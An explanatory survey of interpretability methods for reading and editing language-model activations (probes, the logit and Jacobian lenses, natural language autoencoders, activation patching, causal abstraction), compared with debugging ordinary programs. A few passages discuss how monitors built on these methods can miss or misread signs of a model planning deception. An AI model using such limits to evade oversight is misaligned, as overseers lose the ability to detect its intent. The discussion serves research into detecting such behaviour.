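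Held-out accuracy can also mislead. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters to tell who did what to whom, such as whether a doctor treated a nurse or the reverse. On vectors from the end of the sentence, the probes were 97.5% to 98.9% accurate when training and test sentences used the same pair of nouns. When they were trained on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested on a third, accuracy fell to 28.3%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The vectors clearly contained the roles, but the probes had not found a general direction for "the one who acts". Probes on the noun's own token transferred weakly, with 59% to 64% accuracy.

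A probe also detects only the property labeled in its training data, so it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for. The other methods in use for reading a vector all turn it into words, so researchers don't have to choose a property in advance.

### The logit lens

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. It applies the final normalisation $N$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ straight away:

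$$\text{logit lens}(x^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(x^l)\big)$$

In the width-4 example, the vector after layer 1 was (1, 1, 1, 3), and one token had the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0, 1). Their dot product is 4, or about 2.3 after normalisation. The final vector gives about 2.8. A researcher would conclude that the model was already moving towards predicting this token after layer 1.

The method needs no training or labels, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. This is roughly true in late layers, because each layer only adds to the stream. It is less accurate in earlier layers, where the top tokens are often meaningless. The tuned lens, a related method, corrects for this by training a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee,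 Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that the trained map tends to skip ahead to the answer, which hides intermediate steps that researchers would want to see.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, correct the logit lens in another way, by measuring what a small change to a vector does to later output. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final-layer vector changes when one coordinate of the layer-$l$ vector changes slightly. The Jacobian differs from text to text, so they average it over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

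$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. The lens multiplies a vector by the matrix and then proceeds like the logit lens:

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(x^l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, N(J_l\, x^l)\big)$$

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_l$ set to the identity matrix. Suppose that in the width-4 model, later layers on average add twice the second coordinate to the first. Then $J_1$ turns (1, 1, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 1, 3), and the dot product with (1, 0, 0, 1) rises from 4 with the logit lens to 6 with the Jacobian lens, because the second coordinate, which has no weight in the logit lens, now adds to the token's score.

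Averaging removes effects that are particular to one text and leaves a general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging favours directions whose effects grow over the layers, persist across tokens and stay similar across contexts. The lens may therefore miss something that matters only in one unusual context. However, it takes little compute to make. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that averaging over ten prompts works almost as well as over a thousand.

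#### Layer bands and the share of variance

The lens's output depends strongly on depth. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by their percentage of the model's depth, from 0 to 100. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top tokens are mostly noise before about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they often name abstract concepts and intermediate results, and in the last few layers they switch to predictions of the next token. The researchers placed these boundaries using several statistics, such as how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens and for how many consecutive positions the same token ranks first.

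In one example, the intermediate results of a calculation appear in the readout in order. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

The lens covers a small part of the vector. Each token has its own direction at each layer, a row of $W_U J_l$. Gurnee and colleagues approximated vectors by adding positive multiples of a few of these directions, and called the set of such sums the J-space. At a typical position in the middle band, about 25 directions improved the approximation more than random ones would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

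This 10% can still have a large effect on what the model says. The researchers built vectors for concepts such as particular sports by averaging activations. They split each vector into a J-space part, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item and name it, and swapped its choice for another item as it did so. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainders, scaled to the same size.

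#### What the lens can't express

The lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not show up at all. The researchers also report that they can't make sense of some readouts, and they can't tell whether the early layers lack this kind of content or the lens fails to read it there. In three smaller models, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) measured a capacity of only 0.7 to 2.4 words. The model with the most parameters had the lowest figure, so the paper attributes the results to the limits of what the lens can read, not to the models' memory.

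A list of words also leaves out how they relate. If the top tokens are "spider", "legs" and "eight", the reader can guess the connection, but "user", "model" and "deceive" could mean that the user plans to deceive the model or that the model plans to deceive the user. Dawlah and colleagues tested this with their sentences about doctors and nurses. Probes identified the roles with 57% to 59% accuracy from the J-space part of the vector, no better than from a random subspace of equal size, and with 95% to 98% accuracy from everything the lens leaves out. A monitor that used only the lens would probably fail to distinguish the two plans, though the test covered only simple sentences and a few pairs of nouns.

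### The dispute over a global workspace

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in language models, because the model can report its contents, reason with them and use them in many different tasks. As structural evidence, they found that MLP blocks in the middle band amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

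Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the method is circular. The lens selects content that disposes the model to say a word, so it's unsurprising that this content is reportable. The researchers exclude the last few layers, which are the most reportable, from the workspace by a criterion they call "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel also points to an early third-party analysis of open models that did not find three sharply separate bands of layers.

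*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, call the finding a landmark. They also note that the brain sustains its workspace through recurrent activity, which is largely absent in the model, and that 25 concepts is many more than the three or four items human working memory usually holds. Later experiments narrowed the gap in capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the readout at any moment, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also wanted better evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which a mixture of two country names stayed mixed in early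 layers and resolved abruptly to one country at about layer 38.

Nanda takes no strong view on the analogy but accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens partly reveals. His replication on Qwen3.6-27B had mixed results. The bands were less clean than in Claude, and the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of errors or a weaker model.

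Hoel's objection seems right about consciousness, but it is weaker against using the lens to read vectors. The lens selects for words the model might say, and that alone doesn't guarantee that 21 and 42 appear in the right order. The layer numbers come mostly from one Claude model, so a researcher using another model should measure the bands again.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes a vector in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the vector takes the place of one token's embedding, and writes a description $z$. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to layer $l$. It reads the description and produces a vector $\hat{x}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt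 one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a layer-$l$ vector in place of an embedding. Both copies therefore train first on another model's summaries of the source texts.

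The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average vector scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries alone and 0.6–0.8 after full training. So a few paragraphs of English can capture well over half of the variation in a vector, including relations that a list of single words can't express. The researchers first scale every vector to length 1, so the descriptions carry no information about the original lengths.

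The descriptions can contain invented details, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% to 80% of their statements are true. In the rhyme experiment, the whole prompt was "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," but the description mentioned a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about painting in a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that invented details usually fit the theme of the text. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check important findings by other methods.

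The loss does not require the description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text is sufficient to identify a vector. A false description can identify a vector as well as a true one if the reconstructor has learned which vector it goes with. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence consistent with this argument from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same vectors better than the descriptions did.

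*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that invented claims increase with more training when the reward is for reconstructing a single vector. A cautious description and an overconfident one earn the same reward if they lead to the same best guess of the vector. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for how well it predicts the whole range of vectors that could go with it. This slowed the growth of false claims without making the descriptions less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found early gains on all its auditing tasks, but also that long training can reduce performance on some of them.

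The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it may infer things from clues in the vector that the original model never inferred. A description that mentions deception is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the original model was representing deception at that moment.

### Activation patching

These methods for reading a vector can show only that information is present in it. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the vector and see how the output changes. Activation patching, for example, copies a vector from one run into another.

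Take a model with 12 layers and the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They differ in one token and have the same number of tokens, so the positions line up. The researcher measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other:

$$D = \text{logit}(\text{“ Paris”}) - \text{logit}(\text{“ Rome”})$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 for the France prompt and −3 for the Italy prompt. The researcher saves the vector at " France" after layer 6, runs the Italy prompt, and uses a hook to overwrite the vector at " Italy" after layer 6 with the saved one. Everything else in the run stays as it is, and the later layers continue from the altered state. If $D$ is now 3.3, the patch has restored most of the difference between the two prompts:

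$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Italy}}}{D_{\text{France}} - D_{\text{Italy}}} = \frac{3.3 - (-3)}{4 - (-3)} = 0.9$$

The 0.9 is invented, but the structure of the model fixes the results at several other places, apart from rounding:

| Vector copied from the France run | Share of the difference restored |
|---|---|
| At " of", after any layer | 0 |
| At the country, before layer 1 | 1 |
| At the country, after layer 12 | 0 |
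| At " is", before layer 1 | 0 |
| At " is", after layer 12 | 1 |
| At the country and " is" together, after any layer | 1 |

The vector at " of" is the same in both runs because the country comes later. Before layer 1, the runs differ only in the country's embedding, and after layer 12, only the vector at " is" affects the next token. The later layers depend only on the full set of vectors, so replacing both vectors that differ makes the output match the France run, which explains the last row. An experiment that doesn't reproduce these values has a bug. The results for one position in the middle layers are the informative ones because they show roughly where attention moves the information from the country to " is".

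A successful result such as 0.9 shows that the vector contains some difference between France and Italy that later layers use to produce the answer. It doesn't show which direction carries the difference, since the patch replaced all the coordinates at once. It also doesn't show that the vector already contained "Paris", because the vector may have held only the country, with later layers retrieving the capital.

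A failed patch is harder to interpret. Suppose patching the vector at the country's position after layer 9 restores only 5% of the difference. A probe might still identify the country from that vector almost perfectly. Attention has probably already copied the relevant information to the " is" position, so the original is still present but no longer affects this answer. If both positions hold copies and either one is enough, patching one at a time could fail at both, and only patching them together would show that the model uses them. A patch's effect can also be misleading because the patch creates a state that ordinary text wouldn't, with France at one position and traces of Italy at the next.

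### Present but unused, and used but unreadable

Replacing a whole vector is a blunt test. Gurnee and colleagues exchange only two concepts within it. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for "spider" and "ant". Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ reads off how much of each direction the vector contains, as two numbers $c = V^{+}x$. With $c'$ for the same two numbers in the opposite order, the new vector is

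$$x' = x + V(c' - c).$$

The swap leaves everything at a right angle to the two directions unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and made the swap at every position across a range of layers, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth, than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first represents the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. In Nanda's replication on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better, so overlap with the answer's direction could still explain the result for that model.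 He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy.

The same method shows that a model can represent something without using it for the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the lens showed the name of the language whatever the task was. For the Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The readout showed "Spanish" during that last task too, even though the concept was not steering the text.

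In a second experiment, by contrast, Sonnet 4.5 used information in a form that the lens doesn't read. The model can continue a text with line breaks at the right width, so it must keep some count of the characters in a line. While it did so, no numbers appeared in the readout, and a swap that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't tracking something.

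The effect of removing directions from a vector varies between models. Dawlah and colleagues deleted the ten most active lens directions from the vector at the noun, then asked the model who had acted. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.0% in Gemma-3-27B-IT but only from 79.0% to 76.8% in Qwen3.6-27B. Deleting ten random directions hardly lowered accuracy in the Gemma model, so the J-space seems to matter for roles in that model, even though roles are hard to read from it. They also pushed vectors along a direction for "the one who acts", but this didn't specifically change the roles. They can't tell whether the direction was irrelevant or the push was too weak, because a separate check of their editing method failed on all three models.

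#### Why editing one vector may not be enough

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the rhyme that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned by editing the description of one vector, the one at the line break. They ran both the original description and the edited one, with "mouse" for "rabbit", through the reconstructor, and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two rebuilt vectors. Errors that both reconstructions share cancel out. They then added this direction to the original vector, scaled to a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of its length:

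$$x' = x + \alpha\, \lVert x \rVert \, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The successes are good evidence that the vector influences the rhyme, as the description suggested, but a large edit towards "mouse" could have some effect even if the original plan were mostly outside this vector.

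Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give three possible reasons for the failures. The plan may have its greatest effect at a different layer from the one the autoencoder reads. It may be spread over several tokens, so later layers could still read "rabbit" from positions that the edit didn't touch. Or the reconstructor may not have rebuilt the relevant part of the vector accurately. Researchers can test the first two by patching other layers and several positions at once. The newer autoencoders in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* can take vectors from several positions and layers. This change, together with others that reduce false claims, improved results on tasks such as detecting that a hint had misled a model.

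## Comparison with inspecting variables in an ordinary program

Copying a vector out of a running model resembles using a debugger, the tool with which programmers pause a program and look at its variables. This Python program adds 27 and 64 the way children learn to, by carrying a one:

```python
a, b = 27, 64
ones = a % 10 + b % 10
carry = ones >= 10
tens = a // 10 + b // 10 + carry
print(10 * tens + ones % 10)
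```

A breakpoint on line 4 stops the program just before that line runs. The programmer can then print `carry`, which is `True` (Python counts this as 1 when adding). If the programmer changes `carry` to `False` and resumes the program, it prints 81 instead of 91.

A researcher can go through the same steps with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is":

| Debugger | Language model |
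|---|---|
| Set a breakpoint on line 4 | Register a hook on one layer |
| Run until the program stops there | Run the model until that layer has finished |
| Print `carry` and get `True` | Copy the vector at the last position and get 4,096 numbers |
| Set `carry` to `False` | Patch in the vector from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where nothing is carried |
| Continue and get 81 | Let the later layers run and get an answer that depends on the layer |

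The match is poor in the last two rows because the new vector also contains everything else represented at that position, including any information about 18 and 11. If the researcher patches after the last layer, the model answers 29, the sum of 18 and 11. To get 81, the researcher would have to find the part of the vector that represents the carried one and replace only that part.

A hook normally runs its code and lets the forward pass continue, like a breakpoint that logs a value without pausing the program. Calling Python's `breakpoint()` inside the hook pauses the model, and the debugger can then print the hook's `output` variable with its type and shape. The software that runs a language model is an ordinary program with named variables, but the variable name refers to the whole array, and nothing in the software labels what the 4,096 numbers represent.

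### Olah's comparison with reverse engineering

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared interpretability with a harder kind of programming work. Reverse engineers try to work out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms inside a network, has a similar starting point. Olah's informal note lists these parallels:

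| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary (the compiled file) | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

The number of possible inputs to a program grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can understand a large program by checking what it does on every input. Reverse engineers can understand it from its code, which is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. A network's parameters are also such a description. But a line of code like `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Similarly, each parameter specifies only how earlier activations affect later ones, so understanding the parameters requires understanding the activations.

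A computer's memory has at least as many dimensions as a large set of activations. People can understand it because they can divide it into variables and consider each separately. Olah concludes that researchers must also divide activations into independently understandable pieces, and that this is arguably the central task of the field. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but Olah calls the prospect of one whose memory has no meaningful variables "terrifying". He allows for a few exceptions, such as attention-only transformers, where researchers can describe all the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and skip the values in between.

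The last row of the table lists two counterparts to a variable, a neuron and a direction, but only the direction applies to the residual stream. Processors work on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related bits together. Olah argues that the nonlinear functions in a network often similarly encourage features to line up with neurons. No such function acts on the coordinates of the stream, so a variable there would have to be a direction.

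### What a program variable has and a vector lacks

The debugger uses the name of the variable `carry` to find its place in memory, and its type to interpret the bits there. A snapshot of the residual stream comes with a layer and a position, but its contents have no labels.

Reading and writing are also less exact in a vector, because features overlap. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0), another has (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (0.6, 0.8), so only the second feature is present. The dot product with the first direction is still 0.6. Adding (1, 0) to switch on the first feature also raises the reading for the second from 1 to 1.6. In the debugger, by contrast, `a` stays at 27 when `carry` is set to `False`.

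Assignment replaces a value, so after `carry = False` the variable no longer contains `True`. A layer can only add to the residual stream, so the old value remains unless the layer also cancels it. A probe may therefore still detect the old value after the model has stopped using it.

Reading a residual stream vector is more like reading a raw memory dump from a program without source code. Suppose the dump contains the eight hexadecimal bytes 1B 00 00 00 40 00 00 00. On most computers, these could be two 32-bit numbers, 27 and 64, or one 64-bit number, 274,877,906,971. A reverse engineer can tell which by finding the instructions that read the bytes, much as a researcher can check which later blocks read a direction. The dump is still easier to interpret because, once the engineer has found the boundaries, each byte usually belongs to one variable, whereas each coordinate of a residual stream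 vector may contribute to thousands of features. A dump also normally covers all of the program's memory, while one residual stream snapshot covers a single position.

### Where a model is easier to inspect

In other ways, a model is easier to inspect than a program. Compilers often remove variables to make a program faster, which a debugger then can't show. In a forward pass, every intermediate result exists as a number at some point, and a researcher who controls the software can copy it. Fast inference engines may need to be modified first to allow this.

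A forward pass is also easy to repeat. It depends only on the parameters and the tokens, so repeating it gives the same vectors apart from rounding differences. An ordinary program's behavior can depend on the time, the network connection or which of two threads reaches a line first, so a bug may disappear when the programmer looks for it.

A standard transformer also runs every layer once per forward pass, in the same order for every text. A researcher can therefore match up the activations from two prompts of equal length layer by layer and position by position. An ordinary program can branch and loop, so it may reach a breakpoint many times or never, and two runs that take different branches have no natural step-by-step correspondence.

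Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this access with what neuroscientists have. The only limit on what researchers can observe and change in an artificial network is the computing power their tools need. But the paper also cites a long line of authors who argued that even unlimited access to a brain would leave us far from understanding it. Researchers who can read every number in a network still have to work out how to divide those numbers into variables.

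### Transformers with named variables

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids that problem by starting from the source code. It is a compiler that takes a program in RASP, a small language for operations that transformers can perform, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. A numerical variable takes one dimension, while a variable with a fixed list of possible values takes one per value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the others.

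The main example computes, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has a width of 14. Twelve dimensions hold the inputs, such as the token, its place in the sequence and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. For the text "xacx", which follows a beginning-of-text token, the model writes these values:

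| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first MLP block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention block | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A snapshot of the residual stream at "a" after the second attention block can be read like a debugger's list of variables. `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one` are 1, `frac_prevs` is 0.5, and the other ten dimensions are 0. Addition works like assignment here because only one block writes to each variable's dimensions, and they are 0 until it does.

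Trained models don't have this tidy layout, so Lindner and colleagues tested what happens when the residual stream has fewer dimensions. They added a matrix that compresses the stream and trained only that matrix, to make the compressed model match the original's final output and the output of every layer. The example program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse below 6. With 8 dimensions, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions. The matrix discarded the other letters, which the program doesn't need, and stored token positions in overlapping directions.

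For a second program, which sorts numbers, the compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original used one dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed model seemed to store the target position as a single number. So even when a researcher has the source code, training can change how the model stores a variable so that the old labels no longer fit.

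Tracr models are much simpler than language models. They have no normalisation and can't represent a program that only makes some next tokens more likely than others. Their variables also line up with the coordinates, so they are unrealistically easy to read. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for interpretability methods. A method that can't find `is_x` in a model of width 14 is unlikely to find a similar variable in Llama.

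### Swapping part of a vector like a variable

A trained language model has no source code to consult, but a researcher can guess what program it implements and test the guess. Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a simple program faithfully summarizes a network if changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory as a common framework for many interpretability methods, including activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering.

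In the carrying program, `carry` is `True` in the run on 27 and 64 and `False` in a run on 18 and 11. Copying the `False` into the first run makes the program print 81. If part of the model's vector plays the role of `carry`, copying just that part from the model's second run into its first should make the model answer 81 too. Researchers repeat this test for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the model gives the answer that the program gives after the same swap. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the program and the model.

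The researcher still has to find the right part of the vector. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It learns a rotation of the vector by gradient descent, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back. If the variable takes up a single direction $u$ of length 1, the swap is

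$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (u \cdot x_{\text{source}} - u \cdot x_{\text{base}})\,u,$$

which leaves everything at a right angle to $u$ unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. The new coordinates include a leftover group for activity that has no counterpart in the program.

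The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for two yes-or-no variables. One recorded whether two inputs were equal, and the other whether one word's meaning entails another's, as "dog" entails "animal". The entailment variable, unlike the equality variable, could be divided into representations of the individual inputs. A successful swap therefore doesn't establish that the researcher has found the smallest meaningful unit.

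*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding variables in language models. The benchmark has four tasks, including two-digit arithmetic and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Distributed alignment search, which trains on examples of what the guessed program would do, performed best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train without first guessing a program, were no better than the vector's plain coordinates. This is evidence against dividing the stream into variables first and working out their roles afterwards, though better autoencoders might do better.

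### Maps that make almost any program fit

A rotation is a restrictive way to look for variables, and more flexible maps score higher. In a competition based on the same benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. But a flexible map can raise the score without revealing anything about the model.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved an extreme version of this. If the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any program for a task and any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

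- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs give different vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the program's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Since each vector identifies its input, a complex enough map can calculate any of the program's variables from the vector. By the third assumption, the map can then turn the swapped values into a vector that leads to the program's answer, so the map itself is running the program.

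Their experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also succeeded on networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name, and the networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Rotations gave more believable results, since their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

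One response is to check whether an alignment holds for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, accuracy was low. Generalisation is also central to the reply by Geiger, Harding and Icard. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every program that some map can align with it. But they argue that most such alignments explain little, and that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in untested cases. For example, if a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers by comparing it with each of them, an alignment found with dollars should still work with Turkish lira. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

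Another response is to allow only linear maps, but these can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) searched for the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier attempts with rotations had failed. They used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the vector and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. Swaps now succeeded, most often at layer 20. But the model seems able to add without the "variable" they found. When they deleted its two-dimensional subspace from the stream, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at about 99.1%.

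A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a coordinate $d$ is 1 when the sum involves a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate $s$ is 0 in both runs, and setting it to −10 lowers the model's answer by 10. The search is free to use the new coordinates $z_1 = d$ and $z_2 = s - 5d$. For 27 and 64, these are 1 and −5. Swapping in $z_1 = -1$ from the other run while keeping $z_2$ at −5 gives

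$$s = z_2 + 5z_1 = -5 - 5 = -10,$$

so the answer drops from 91 to 81, just as if the model had used $d$ all along. In the five-line program, this would be like reading `carry` from a log file that the program never uses, then changing `tens` to get the expected result.

*Parasite Features* also trained a map on Pythia-1B for a deliberately absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The swaps strongly shifted the model's preferences in line with the rule, although no competent model of English follows it. Deleting the supposed variable is therefore a useful second test, though it isn't conclusive either, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

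### Tracing values through a small model

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied a model whose task was to run programs, so they knew which variables it had to keep track of. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for one variable's value. This is a shortened example:

```
b=8
q=b
z=q
#z:
```

To answer 8, the model has to follow the chain from `z` to `q` to `b`. The programs in the study have chains of up to four steps, along with irrelevant assignments. A transformer with 12 layers and a width of 512, trained on 450,000 programs, was over 99.9% accurate on new ones.

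To trace a value, they changed the number at the start of the chain, ran the model on the altered program and patched the resulting vectors into the original run, one position and layer at a time. If the model then gave the new number, the patched vector contained the value and the model was using it. In programs that needed the general method, the value moved along the chain from the "8" to the "b" on the second line and then the "q" on the third, mostly in layers 6 to 9. By layer 10 it had reached the "z" in the question, and attention heads in layer 11 moved it to the final colon, where the model predicts the answer.

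Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream in this model as addressable memory. A debugger would find the value of `z` in one place, but a researcher has to look for it at different positions in different layers. The model also seems to keep only the values needed for the answer, so its activations may not contain a full list of the program's variables.

Early in training, the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick the number on the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56%, and only later learned to follow chains. The finished model still uses the first-line shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 of a program with a longer chain, the model usually copies the number to the colon in the earliest layers. Someone who traced only such programs would conclude that the model doesn't follow chains.

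The researchers then looked for separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. They used principal component analysis to reduce the vectors entering layer 6 to 256 directions, and trained classifiers that relied on as few of these as possible. The classifiers used 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the expected effect 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08% of the time. These swaps are less open to the objection in *Parasite Features*, because the researchers chose the directions to predict the values, not to make swaps succeed. The experiment used one small model trained on a single artificial task, so it shows that a transformer can learn something like variables, but not how common this is in large language models.

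### Whether networks have discrete features at all

The comparison with variables assumes that a network's activations contain separate features to find. There is strong evidence that networks represent many properties as directions, but the claim that a complete list of such features would describe everything a network computes is much more speculative.

One objection is that a system can behave as if it knows something without storing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess program may choose one move over another based on a search through thousands of positions, with no single variable containing the reasons. Similarly, the five-line program gives the same answer for 27 + 64 and 64 + 27, but no variable stores the fact that order doesn't matter. Inspecting the variables in a debugger wouldn't reveal that fact, and a complete list of a network's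 features might miss similar ones.

It is also unclear what counts as a single feature. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. A sparse autoencoder with enough capacity might learn nine features, such as "red circle", instead of the six that the network uses. With even more capacity, it could learn one feature for every example in its data, which would explain nothing. A variable that the network does use may also have no meaning outside the computation. A loop counter, for example, matters to a program but doesn't describe anything in the program's input, so someone who labels features by the texts that activate them might never recognise a similar variable in a network.

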